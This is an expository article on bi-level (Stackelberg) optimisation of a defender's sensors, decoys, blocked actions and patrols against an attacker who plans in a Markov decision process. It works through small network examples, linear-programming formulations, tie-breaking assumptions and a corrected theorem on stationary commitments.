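# Bi-level optimisation of a defender's strategy against a best-responding attacker in Markov decision processes

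## Attack planning as a Markov decision process, and the advantage of moving first

The defender of a computer network or a harbour usually has to choose protections before any attack begins, and an attacker can often study them before acting. The attack may take many steps, some of which fail. Operations researchers and game theorists treat this situation as one optimisation problem inside another. In the inner problem, the attacker takes the defence as given and finds the best multi-step plan against it, using a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential decisions with uncertain outcomes. In the outer problem, the defender looks for the defence, such as which links to block or how patrols should move, that gives the best result once the attacker has responded.

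The idea of optimising against a foreseen reply goes back to Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 changed Cournot's model of two competing firms so that one firm anticipates the other's reaction. In the example in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025), this raises the leading firm's profit from 1/9 to 1/8 and lowers the other's from 1/9 to 1/16, measured in the same units. Bracken and McGill brought such nested problems into operations research in the 1970s under the name bi-level optimisation, although *A Framework for Generalized Benders' Decomposition and Its Application to Multilevel Optimization* (2021) traces computational work on them to at least the 1960s. Security researchers adopted the approach from 2006 as the "Stackelberg security game", and by 2007 it was being used to set random checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles airport. *Stackelberg Security Games*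 (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) lists a later version in which the attacker replies with a complete plan for an MDP.

### An intruder in a small network

Suppose an intruder has taken over an office workstation and wants to copy a database elsewhere on the same network. The MDP has four states: the intruder is on the workstation, on a file server, on the database, or out, meaning that the attack is over. In each state, the intruder has a set of available actions. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward R(s,a) is the intruder's immediate gain from taking a in s. The start distribution μ(s) is the chance that the attack begins in s, and here it always begins on the workstation. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The numbers below are illustrative,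 with γ = 0.8.

| State | Action | What happens next | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation | Pivot | 75%: file server; 25%: still on the workstation | 0 |
| Workstation | Direct attack | 50%: database; 50%: out | 0 |
| File server | Exploit | 75%: database; 25%: out | 0 |
| Database | Copy | out | 100 |
| Out | Nothing | out | 0 |

In security, discounting can represent the risk that an attack is cut short, as well as the attacker's impatience. If every step carries an additional 20% chance that the attack ends, the expected undiscounted total of the rewards equals the discounted total with γ = 0.8. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) use the same equivalence in their textbook draft, *Reinforcement Learning*, to estimate discounted values from runs that stop at random.

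*Optimal Decoy Resource Allocation for Proactive Defense in Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2023) uses a model of this kind. Its probabilistic attack graph maps the steps an intruder can take through a system when steps can fail. Some states are targets with a nonnegative reward, and any action at a target leads to a "sink" state, the counterpart of "out" above.

A state can be any description of the situation that contains everything about the past that affects what can happen next. If an account locks after three wrong passwords, the number of wrong passwords so far must be part of the state. In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026), a state consists of the security controls that the attacker can currently work on and the number of failures so far at each of them. Counting failures quickly multiplies the number of states.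 The same paper gives a reason to include them anyway, which is that assuming an attacker who follows a rule of thumb, and so cannot switch sensibly between routes, can lead to much worse results for either side.

### The best plan, and why it can be simple

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the entire history of the attack and may involve randomness. It is stationary if it depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it involves no randomness. A policy's value function gives the expected discounted total reward from each state onward. V(s) denotes the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s. A policy that achieves this value is a best response to the defence that shaped the MDP.

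V satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, named after Richard Bellman:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]  for every state s.

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to. The small network can be solved backwards from the database, which is worth 100. The file server is worth 0.8 × 0.75 × 100 = 60. On the workstation, a direct attack is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40. Pivoting is worth 0.8 × (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × V), where V is the value of the workstation, because a failed pivot leaves the intruder there. Solving for V gives 45, so the intruder pivots, and keeps pivoting until it succeeds. Cutting the link to the file server would lower the intruder's expected value by only 5, because the direct attack is still worth 40.

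The policy just found is deterministic and stationary, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that every MDP of this kind (they assume finitely many actions and bounded rewards) has an optimal policy of that form. Their argument has two parts. Take any policy, however elaborate, and look at what it prescribes after the attack has reached state s′ by some particular path. Those remaining instructions are themselves a policy that starts afresh from s′, so they cannot be worth more than V(s′), whatever the path was. The past therefore gives the planner nothing to exploit beyond the current state. Nor does the date matter, because the future looks the same from step 3 as from step 300. (With a fixed deadline it would not, and the best rule would then depend on the steps remaining.)

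An attacker can't do better by randomising than by choosing the best action, because a randomised choice is worth the average of the actions it mixes, and an average never exceeds its largest term. In the example, an intruder who tossed a fair coin at every turn to choose between pivoting and the direct attack would get about 42.2, which lies between the 40 and 45 earned by always choosing one or the other.

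Both parts of the theorem assume that the attacker is the only decision-maker, so that transition probabilities and rewards stay fixed while it plans. This holds once the defender has committed to a defence and does not react. The value function is unique, but several policies may achieve it, and the attacker's choice among them may matter a great deal to the defender.

### Two linear programs for the same plan

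The maximum in the Bellman equation makes it awkward to place inside a larger optimisation. A linear program, meaning the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints, avoids the maximum. *Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization* (2022) credits this formulation to Manne in 1960, with d'Epenoux following in 1963. The first of two programs has one variable v(s) per state, a candidate for the value of that state:

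minimise Σₛ μ(s) v(s)

subject to v(s) ≥ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)  for every state s and action a.

The Bellman equation sets the value of a state equal to the worth of its best action, while the program requires only that v(s) be at least the worth of each action. The program minimises v even though the attacker wants to maximise, and Cevher (2025), in *Lecture 3*, explains why this works. Substituting any v that meets the constraints into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives a result that is nowhere larger than v. Repeating the substitution never increases the values, and they converge to V. Every v that meets the constraints is therefore at least V in every state. Since V itself meets the constraints, minimising v gives V.

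In the example, the program returns 45 for the workstation, 60 for the file server and 100 for the database. The constraint for pivoting holds with equality and the one for the direct attack has a slack of 5, so the solution also identifies pivoting as the best action. If the weights μ(s) are positive for every state, V is the only solution. If all the weight is on one starting state, the program still gives the right value there and at the states a best plan visits, but v may be too high elsewhere.

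Every linear program has a companion, its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual here has one variable x(s,a) for each pair of a state and an action:

maximise Σₛ,ₐ R(s,a) x(s,a)

subject to Σₐ x(s,a) = μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′)  for every state s, and x(s,a) ≥ 0.

The variable x(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times that the attacker takes action a in state s, and together these values form an occupancy measure. The equality constraint is a conservation law: visits to a state equal the attacks that start there plus the discounted arrivals. For the pivoting intruder, the first attempt on the workstation counts as 1. A second attempt happens with probability 0.25 and is discounted by 0.8, so it adds 0.2. The third adds 0.04, and the total over all attempts is 1.25. The file server then receives 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.25 = 0.75 expected discounted visits, and the database receives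 0.45. Multiplying 0.45 by the reward of 100 gives 45, the same value as before.

Many texts, including Cevher's lecture and the Agarwal textbook, rescale x by the constant factor 1 − γ so that its entries form a probability distribution.

Any admissible x defines a policy that takes action a in state s with probability x(s,a) / Σₐ′ x(s,a′). Conversely, each stationary policy has an occupancy measure that satisfies the constraints. This correspondence is useful because the attacker's value is linear in x but non-convex in the policy's probabilities. A cap on an expected total over the whole attack, such as the noise it makes, adds one linear inequality, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes of budget constraints in general.

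The dual variables also give the rate at which the attacker's value changes with the rewards. If each pivot attempt carried a penalty of 1 point, the workstation's value would drop from 45 to 43.75, a fall of 1.25, which is exactly the occupancy of that action. At a penalty of 4 points the two routes tie at 40, and above 4 the intruder switches to the direct attack and the value stays at 40. The best response therefore changes abruptly at 4, while the attacker's value is continuous, with a kink at that point.

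Linear programs also have a computational advantage. Solving the Bellman equation by repeated substitution takes more rounds as γ approaches 1, whereas Agarwal and colleagues point out that the linear program gives an exact solution in time polynomial in the length of the MDP's description. The problem is therefore tractable for a single planner, provided someone can write down all the states.

### Why moving first can pay

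Fixing a defence and letting the attacker see it can hurt the defender, as announcing Rock would in rock-paper-scissors. It can also help, as Conitzer (2016) shows with a small game in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. The defender picks a row and the attacker a column, once each. Each cell gives the defender's payoff and then the attacker's. The payoffs do not describe a real target.

| | Attacker: Left | Attacker: Right |
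|---|---|---|
| Defender: Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Defender: Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both sides choose at the same time, the defender does better with Up whichever column the attacker picks. The attacker can work this out and plays Left, so each side gets 1. Suppose instead that the defender can commit, meaning it fixes a choice that it cannot take back and that the attacker knows before moving. If the defender commits to Down, the attacker's best reply is Right, and the defender gets 2. A mere promise to play Down would fail, because the attacker knows the defender would gain by switching to Up afterwards.

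The defender can do better with a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over actions. Suppose the defender commits to Up with probability p and Down with probability 1 − p. The attacker sees p but not the action drawn, and expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right. Right is the better reply as long as p is below one half, and the defender then gets 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p on average. This is 2.49 at p = 0.49 and approaches 2.5 as p approaches one half. If the attacker could see which action was drawn, randomising would not help, and the defender could again get at most 2.

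At p = 0.5, the attacker is indifferent between Right, which gives the defender 2.5, and Left, which gives the defender 0.5, so the optimal p depends on how ties are broken. Strong tie-breaking assumes that the attacker picks the reply that is best for the defender, which makes p = 0.5 optimal. Weak tie-breaking assumes the worst reply, and then no optimal p exists, because the defender can always do better by moving p a little closer to 0.5. Salas calls these assumptions optimistic and pessimistic. Most work on security games assumes strong tie-breaking, because the defender can usually adjust the commitment very slightly to make the preferred reply strictly better for the attacker.

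With strong tie-breaking, committing to the best mixed strategy never leaves the defender worse off than a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating alone. The defender can always commit to its equilibrium strategy. Every action the attacker used in equilibrium is then still a best reply, and the attacker picks whichever best reply is best for the defender. The defender's gain can come entirely from this tie-breaking. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes a game in which the leader commits to exactly the equilibrium probability and still earns more, while the follower's payoff does not change.

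In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a defender neither gains nor loses by committing first to an optimal mixed strategy. In a general-sum game, any gain from moving first comes from the part of the two sides' interests that is not directly opposed.

One can find the best commitment in a small game by solving a linear program for each of the attacker's actions. Each program finds the defender's best mixed strategy among those that make that action a best reply, and the defender keeps the best result. The example needs two such programs, and a basic security game, in which the attacker chooses a target, needs one per target. An attacker who plans in an MDP has one possible reply for every deterministic policy, so twenty states with two actions each give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, replies. If the defender also acts over many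 steps, the form of the commitment becomes a problem too. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues point out in *Computing Stackelberg Strategies in Stochastic Games* that stationary strategies, which are always sufficient for a lone planner, are generally not optimal for the player who commits.

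## The defender's problem as one optimisation inside another

Comparing the attacker's replies one by one is hopeless when there are a million of them, so researchers write the attacker's whole planning problem into the defender's problem as a constraint. Let x stand for the defender's choice (and no longer for an occupancy measure), and let X be the set of choices that the defender can afford. Each x creates its own MDP, with transition probabilities Pₓ and rewards Rₓ. In that MDP a policy π earns the attacker an expected total V_A(x, π) and the defender an expected total V_D(x, π), both counted from the start distribution μ. The defender's problem is:

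choose x in X to maximise V_D(x, π)

subject to π ∈ argmax V_A(x, π′), taken over all policies π′.

Here "argmax" means the set of policies that reach the maximum, which are the attacker's best responses to x. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) calls the set of pairs (x, π) that satisfy such a constraint the inducible region. Much of the difficulty arises because this region is not convex. In the small network above, the intruder pivots when the penalty on pivoting is 0 and attacks directly when it is 10. The midpoint of these two pairs is a penalty of 5 with an intruder who mixes both actions equally, which is outside the region because attacking directly is strictly better at 5. A method that moves in straight lines between good solutions can therefore leave the region immediately.

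The model can limit spending through X, for example with a cap of k sensors, or by subtracting the cost of each measure from the defender's payoff. A limit on the outcome, such as "the attacker must reach the database with probability at most 0.1", is harder to handle because if the attacker has two equally good replies, one may respect the limit and the other break it. Pujara and Sinha note that writers on the subject often avoid such constraints for this reason.

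### A six-node network

A small example from *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) illustrates the formulation. An attacker at an entry node A wants to reach a target T through B, through C, or by a longer route through D and then E. The attacker moves only while the defender is away, so a route succeeds if the defender's absence lasts long enough for the attacker to finish it. The probability of success is 0.80 for each short route and 0.35 for the long one.

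The simplified version used here puts all of a route's risk into its first step. For example, an attacker who sets out for B arrives with probability 0.80, and otherwise the attack ends. The attacker receives a reward of 1 for reaching T and no other rewards, so the attacker's value is the probability of reaching T. Rewards are undiscounted (γ = 1), which causes no problems because every attack ends within three steps. The defender can put sensors on B, C, D and E. The attacker sees where the sensors are and is caught on entering a node with a sensor.

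| Sensors on | Attacker's best route | Probability of reaching T |
|---|---|---|
| No node | B or C | 0.80 |
| B | C | 0.80 |
| C | B | 0.80 |
| D or E | B or C | 0.80 |
| B and C | D, then E | 0.35 |

A single fixed, visible sensor has no effect at any node, because the attacker walks around it. Two sensors can be placed in six ways, and only the pair on B and C helps. A defender who judged a sensor by how much traffic passed its node before installation would greatly overestimate the value of one at B.

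### What the defender can change

The literature uses four main kinds of decision variable, which differ in the part of the attacker's MDP that they alter.

| Defender's choice | What x records | What changes for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 0 or 1 for each place that can hold one | Transitions: a watched state leads to "caught" |
| Blocked actions | 0 or 1 for each protective measure | The list of available actions |
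| Decoys and added costs | An amount for each fake target or hindered step | Rewards, and a decoy also ends the attack |
| A moving policy | Probabilities of the defender's own actions in each state | Transitions and rewards |

For sensors, Ma, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Sensor Allocation against Attackers with Uncertain Intentions*, set Pₓ(caught | s, a) = 1 for every action a if x(s) = 1, and leave the transitions from s alone if x(s) = 0. Since "caught" is worth nothing, the future part of the Bellman equation becomes

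γ (1 − x(s)) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

The defender's unknown x(s) now multiplies the attacker's unknown V(s′), so the constraints, which were linear for a lone planner, are nonlinear in the two unknowns together. The modeller must also decide whether an attacker caught on a valuable state still collects that state's reward. In the version of the game with separate payoffs for the two sides, Ma and colleagues give both sides zero when the attacker is caught there, so the sensor changes rewards as well as transitions.

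Real detectors miss some attacks and often look for only one kind of exploit. *Synthesis of Proactive Sensor Placement In Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2022) therefore attaches each detector to a state-action pair (s,a), with a probability ε(s,a) that it misses an attempt. The attacker's chance of getting through on a watched step is the chance without the detector multiplied by ε(s,a). The detector can also catch an attempt that would have failed anyway.

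Blocking, or interdiction, removes actions from the attacker's options. *Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans* (Letchford and Vorobeychik, 2013) lets the defender buy mitigations, each of which removes one or more attack actions. To cover the removal of a starting capability, such as a stolen access card, it treats holding the card as the result of a free action that anyone can take at the start and that the defender can block. In the six-node network, blocking the step from A to B has the same effect as a visible sensor on B, unless the attacker is already on B when the defence is installed. Kouam and Rass allow for this case, since their defender doesn't know where the attacker is.

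Taking actions away from the attacker can never raise the attacker's best value, but it can lower the defender's payoff if the two sides value outcomes differently. For example, if the defender blocks access to a stale customer list, an intruder who was about to copy it may instead turn to a payroll system that is worth about the same to the intruder but far more to the firm.

Decoys and action penalties influence the attacker through rewards. In the decoy model of Ma and colleagues, the defender spreads a total budget h over a set of candidate states. A state that receives an amount y(s) > 0 looks to the attacker like a target worth y(s), and reaching it ends the attack. The defender may also attach negative rewards to selected actions to discourage them. Here x is a list of continuous amounts, whereas for sensors or blocks it records whether each one is present.

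The fourth kind of choice is the defender's own behaviour over time: a patrol, or a "moving-target defence" that keeps changing a system's addresses or configuration so that what the attacker has learned goes stale. Let x(d|s) be the probability that the defender takes action d in state s. If the attacker knows these probabilities but not the action drawn, the attacker faces an MDP with averaged ingredients:

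Pₓ(s′|s,a) = Σ_d x(d|s) P(s′|s,d,a) and Rₓ(s,a) = Σ_d x(d|s) R(s,d,a).

Once the defender's strategy is fixed, it becomes part of the attacker's environment. *Timing-Aware Two-Player Stochastic Games with Self-Triggered Control* (2025) describes a defender who announces a rule for rotating configurations and must keep to it forever, so the adversary treats the rule as a known drift in the environment. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) likewise makes the rotation policy the outer variable and the attacker's best response the inner constraint. Averaging over the defender's actions requires the strategy x to depend only on the current state. If the defender's behaviour depends on the past, the relevant past has to be included in the state, which makes the attacker's MDP larger.

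Li and colleagues show the growth in a simple case. They fix the rotation schedule in advance, as a random process that moves from configuration i to configuration j with a known probability, and optimise the sensors given that schedule. The attacker's state then combines its position in the network with the current configuration. An exploit launched under configuration i takes effect under j. If the exploit doesn't exist under j, for example because an address has changed, the attacker stays in the same position while the configuration changes. With five configurations, the attacker has five times as many states to plan over. Sensors can move too, and one that switches at random between B and C does better than any fixed sensor.

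### Whose loss, and whose picture of the network

In the zero-sum case V_D = −V_A, and the problem shortens to

minimise over x in X the maximum over π of V_A(x, π).

Kouam and Rass write their sensor problem both as this min-max and in the equivalent two-level form. A general-sum problem can't be shortened this way, because the attacker maximises one quantity and the defender cares about another. Ma and colleagues treat both cases for sensors. In their general-sum version, the defender has a cost C(s,a) for each action the attacker might take in each state, and C need not match the attacker's reward. A problem can be general-sum even when the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains from each goal. This was true of the problems on which Letchford and Vorobeychik tested their method, because the attacker's objective also included the cost of the plan's steps and the defender's included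 the cost of mitigations.

The defender has to know V_A to solve these problems. If it knows only that the attacker is one of several types with different rewards, it can maximise its average result over the types, as Letchford and Vorobeychik do, or minimise its worst regret, as Ma and colleagues do in the sensor paper. Regret for a type is the gap between the result of the chosen defence and the result of the best defence against that type.

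So far the attacker has planned in the true MDP. Once the defender hides or fakes something, the attacker chooses π to be optimal in the MDP it believes in, but the defender's payoff comes from running π in the true one. In Li and colleagues' model, visible intrusion detectors appear in both MDPs, while stealthy sensors appear only in the true one. One such sensor is a vulnerability that the defender has quietly patched but that still looks open, so that anyone who tries to exploit it sets off an alarm. The inner problem therefore includes only the visible detectors, and the outer objective includes both kinds of sensor.

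Kouam and Rass distinguish three states of knowledge: an attacker may see the sensors, hold probabilistic beliefs about them, or have no information and consider every placement equally likely. In the six-node network, a single sensor is useless against an attacker who sees it. If an attacker with no information picks B, a sensor on B stops the attack completely. Commitment helps a defender only to the extent that the attacker learns about it, and a visible sensor that every attacker avoids may be less useful than a hidden one.

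A decoy falls in between. The attacker sees it perfectly well and is wrong about what it is.

### A decoy, and a jump

The network now also has a decoy that the attacker can try to reach directly from A. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.90. The attacker believes the decoy is worth y, on a scale where T is worth 1. The defender has no sensors and, as in Ma and colleagues' work, succeeds if the attacker ends up on the decoy, so its payoff is the probability of that event.

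The attacker compares 0.90y with the 0.80 available through B or C. The two are equal at y = 0.80/0.90, or about 0.889.

| y | Decoy's worth to the attacker | Attacker's best response | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | B or C | 0 |
| 0.88 | 0.792 | B or C | 0 |
| 0.889 (exactly 8/9) | 0.80 | B, C or the decoy | 0 or 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | Decoy | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | Decoy | 0.90 |

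The attacker's value, the larger of 0.80 and 0.90y, changes smoothly apart from a kink, but the defender's payoff is 0 up to the threshold and 0.90 beyond it. Ma and colleagues prove a lemma that explains the jump. As long as the same decoys are switched on, the defender's value under a fixed attack policy does not depend on the amounts, so the amounts matter only through the policy the attacker picks. An attacker with a finite number of deterministic policies can only switch from one to another, so the defender's payoff consists of flat stretches with jumps between them. On a flat stretch, a small change in y has no effect, which gives a hill-climbing method no direction to move in.

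The threshold depends on the rest of the defence. With sensors on B and C, the attacker's best real route is worth only 0.35, so the attacker chooses the decoy once y reaches 0.389.

At exactly 8/9 the attacker is indifferent, so the two-level problem as written above has no definite answer. Pujara and Sinha, and Stein and Zemkoho (2026) in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*, put the outer "min" in quotation marks to flag this. At this threshold, strong tie-breaking gives the defender 0.90 and weak tie-breaking gives it 0. Some authors take a weighted average, which would be 0.45 with equal weights.

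If adding decoy value does not reduce the defender's payoff, the choice of tie-breaking rule hardly matters, since any y above the threshold earns 0.90 under either rule. Suppose instead that each unit of y reduces the payoff by 0.1. Under strong tie-breaking, the best choice is the threshold itself, y = 8/9, with a payoff of 0.90 − 0.089 = 0.811. Under weak tie-breaking, the payoff rises as y decreases towards 8/9, from 0.810 at y = 0.90 to 0.811 at y = 0.89, but drops to −0.089 at y = 8/9. The payoffs therefore have a least upper bound that no choice of y attains.

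Pujara and Sinha give conditions under which an optimum exists. Under strong tie-breaking, it is enough that the functions are smooth, the set of possibilities is closed and bounded, and the constraints satisfy a regularity condition. Under weak tie-breaking, they also require the set of best responses to be "lower semi-continuous", meaning that any reply which is optimal at one x can be approached by replies that are optimal at nearby values of x. The decoy violates this condition because going for it is optimal at y = 8/9, but at any smaller y neither that reply nor any reply close to it is optimal.

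Weak tie-breaking also has a reputation for being harder to compute. Pujara and Sinha describe it as effectively a three-level problem, since the defender must track which of the attacker's tied replies is worst. Stein and Zemkoho disagree that it must be harder. They have a new way to write such problems on a single level, which did better than existing methods in their early numerical tests. It requires, among other things, that for a fixed x the inner problem be convex and the defender's objective be concave in the attacker's variables. An attacker's MDP meets these two conditions when written over occupancy measures, where both sides' values are linear.

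### Whether to count on a friendly tie

The modelling tool in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) makes the strong assumption, common in security research, that the defender can choose among targets that are equally good for the attacker. Under this assumption, the tool's allocation cut the defender's expected loss by about 80% in one randomly generated security game, compared with spreading protection evenly.

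The usual justification for assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour is that the defender can settle a tie with a tiny adjustment to its strategy. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) gives this argument a mathematical basis. The payoffs that a leader can get under different ways of breaking ties form an interval, and in a generic game, roughly one with no coincidences among its payoffs, that interval is a single point. The defender can then come as close as it likes to the strong value even if the attacker breaks every tie against it. The decoy with a cost behaves this way.

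The argument assumes that the defender can adjust the strategy slightly, which may not be possible. If the decoy budget were exactly 8/9, the defender's payoff would be 0.90 under strong tie-breaking, but 0 if the attacker broke the tie the other way, and the defender could not prevent this. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) gives a less contrived example of the same failure, in which one guard protects four targets by following one of four fixed schedules. The strong solution splits the guard's time equally over the first three schedules and gives the defender −1/3, provided the attacker chooses the second target. If coverage could be adjusted freely, the defender could induce that choice by moving a little coverage from the second target to the others. But the schedules tie the targets' coverage together, so every small change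 makes some other target more attractive. The best payoff the defender can secure near the strong solution is about −2/3. Splitting the guard's time equally between the first and fourth schedules secures nearly −1/2, so the strong solution both overstates the defender's payoff and selects the wrong plan.

Guo and colleagues add that ties are common in security games. An algorithm that wastes no protection keeps adding coverage to the most attractive target until it is no more attractive than the next, so it creates ties by design. They propose ranking each strategy by its "utility guarantee", the payoff the defender can secure by deviating arbitrarily little from that strategy, even if the attacker breaks ties against the defender. They show that a best strategy by this measure always exists.

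Sensors and blocked actions leave even less room, because the defender cannot adjust them by arbitrarily small amounts. Letchford and Vorobeychik therefore regard weak tie-breaking as the more reasonable assumption for deterministic defences. They computed solutions under both tie-breaking assumptions, on planning problems with between 46 and 490 possible attack actions, and found no discernible difference in the defender's utility. I would not rely heavily on this result, because the defender's losses equalled the attacker's gains on every goal, so two plans that tied for the attacker could differ for the defender only if their costs differed. In a fully zero-sum game, ties cannot hurt the defender, because replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally good for the defender.

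Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, study the recommended strategy instead of its value. They call a strong solution unstable if, at the defender's chosen strategy, the attacker has another best response that leaves the defender worse off. For payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution, they prove that with probability one the best commitment is unique, and is either deterministic and stable or randomised and unstable. While one attacker reply stays strictly best, the defender's payoff is linear in the defender's probabilities, so the defender can keep improving it by shifting those probabilities until it reaches a pure action or another reply ties. The optimum in Conitzer's game above is at such a tie, and is randomised and unstable. Bulinski and colleagues also show that the defender's loss from the other best response is rarely tiny. If payoffs are drawn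 uniformly from −W to W, the chance that the optimum is randomised and this loss is below Δ is at most proportional to Δ/W.

Their theorems concern games written as a table of payoffs. An attacker's MDP can be written this way, with one column per deterministic policy, but the entries are far from random. Two policies that differ only in states the attack never visits always tie, which is harmless. In the six-node network, B and C also tie, because the two routes are identical.

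Near a jump in the defender's payoff, an error in the model can do as much harm as the attacker breaking a tie against the defender. Suppose the defender sets y = 0.90, just above the threshold, but the routes through B and C actually succeed with probability 0.82. The threshold is then 0.911, so the attacker ignores the decoy and the defender's payoff before costs drops from 0.90 to 0. The same happens if the attacker reaches the decoy with probability 0.88 instead of 0.90. Setting y higher than necessary does little harm, since raising it from 0.889 to 0.95 adds only about 0.006 to the defender's costs at the price assumed earlier.

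The defender therefore benefits from setting y above the minimum needed to attract a perfectly rational attacker, and *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) gives a way to choose the margin. The follower may choose any reply whose value is within δ of the best, and the leader plans for whichever of these is worst for the leader. With δ = 0.05, the decoy has to beat the real routes by more than 0.05, which requires y above 0.944. The δ that a defender can guard against is limited by the largest lead it can give one reply over the others in the attacker's eyes. The same paper calls the smallest of these leads, taken over all the follower's actions, the inducibility gap. If the decoy cannot plausibly look more valuable than T, y is at most 1 and the decoy's lead over the real routes is at most 0.10. An attacker with a δ above 0.10 may still go for T.

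## Proofs about the form of the best commitment

A defender who patrols or keeps reconfiguring a network, unlike one who places sensors once, chooses again at every step and must decide what those choices may depend on. The most general rules let them depend on everything that has happened so far, but there are far too many such rules to search. In *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*, Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025) count 2⁵⁸⁵ deterministic rules for one player over only four steps of a test game with four states and two actions per player. A stationary rule needs just one probability distribution per state, which makes it attractive to search only stationary rules. In 2012 two researchers published an incorrect proof that the defender loses nothing by this restriction.

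### The attacker's reply to a stationary defender

The corresponding statement about the attacker is true. Against a stationary defender who draws a fresh action at every step, the attacker plans with transition probabilities and rewards averaged over the defender's actions. These averages do not depend on how or when the attack reached a state, so the attacker faces an ordinary MDP and, by the theorem for a lone planner, has a deterministic stationary best reply.

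The argument doesn't apply to the defender, because the defender isn't replying to a fixed attacker strategy. In Conitzer's small game, the defender gains by committing to Down even though Up would be better against the attacker's reply. The usual proof that stationary Nash equilibria exist relies on each side's strategy being a best reply to the other's, so it doesn't apply to commitments.

### The false theorem

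Vorobeychik and Singh (2012), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, studied games in which both sides act in every state and the defender commits first. Their Theorem 1 stated that, under strong tie-breaking, some stationary commitment with a deterministic stationary reply is always optimal. They presented this as proof of what Basilico and colleagues had only assumed in earlier work on patrolling.

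Their argument began with the best stationary commitment and the attacker's reply to it. They claimed that if both sides follow these policies from tomorrow on, the defender can't gain by doing something else today. Repeating this step backwards from a distant date would then show that no policy of any kind does better.

Vorobeychik and Singh (2012), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games (Corrected Version)*, label the theorem "FALSE" and give two reasons. They had assumed that one commitment could be the best from every starting state. They had also worked backwards in time. This was a mistake because what the defender does tomorrow can depend on what the attacker does today, and the attacker takes this into account. The corrected paper keeps the integer programs, but they now compute only the best stationary commitment.

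The original claim that stationary policies suffice still appears in the abstract of Vorobeychik and Singh's *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, both on the conference publisher's page and in the ML Anthology index.

### A threat that costs nothing

Vincent Conitzer supplied the counterexample in the corrected version. Play moves from state 1 to state 2 to state 3 whatever the players do, and then stays in state 3, where nothing more happens. Only the attacker's choice matters in state 1, and only the defender's matters in state 2. The original uses a large number M and a small number ε, and this example sets M = 100 and ε = 1.

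| State | Choice | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacker plays Left | −100 | 1 |
| 1 | Attacker plays Right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Defender plays Up | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | Defender plays Down | 0 | 0 |

(The corrected paper prints the index 1 on three of the four payoffs for state 2. The argument only makes sense if they belong to state 2, as in the table.)

A stationary defender plays Up in state 2 with a fixed probability, whatever the attacker did before. The attacker's expected loss in state 2 is therefore the same whether or not it plays Left in state 1, so it plays Left for the extra point, and the defender loses 100.

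Suppose instead that the defender commits to Up if the attacker played Left, and to Down otherwise. With γ = 0.9, Left is now worth 1 − 0.9 × 100 = −89 to the attacker and Right is worth 0, so the attacker plays Right and the defender loses nothing. The defender never has to carry out the threat, and would lose nothing by doing so. Punishing Left with a probability of only 2% is enough, since Left is then worth 1 − 0.02 × 90 = −0.8. The gap between the best stationary commitment and the best commitment overall grows without limit as M grows.

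The attacker's move in state 1 does not affect what can happen next, so a modeller could reasonably leave it out of the state. It matters only because the defender can choose to respond to it. Splitting state 2 into "after Left" and "after Right" would make the good commitment stationary again, in a larger game. Vorobeychik and Singh suggest the same approach for patrols whose next move depends on several earlier ones, where a state can be a short sequence of the defender's recent positions.

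The threat also requires the defender to know what the attacker did. In many intrusions the defender finds out late or never, so it cannot adapt its behaviour to the attacker's actions in time.

### When stationary commitments are enough

In a zero-sum game where both sides discount at the same rate, the defender loses nothing by using only stationary commitments. Committing first brings no advantage there, and a stationary Nash equilibrium always exists, so the defender can commit to its part of that equilibrium. The counterexample suggests why memory doesn't help in this case. To threaten an attacker, the defender must hold back some harm and inflict it only after a bad move. In a zero-sum game the defender gains from every harm to the attacker, so it has no reason to hold back.

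Vorobeychik and Singh prove the same for team games, in which both players receive identical payoffs and discount equally. A single planner choosing both players' actions has an optimal deterministic stationary policy, and each player follows its own part of that policy. The follower has no better response, because the planner could have made the same improvement. Team games have little to do with attackers, but this result covers the other extreme, so memory can help only when the two players' interests are partly opposed and partly aligned.

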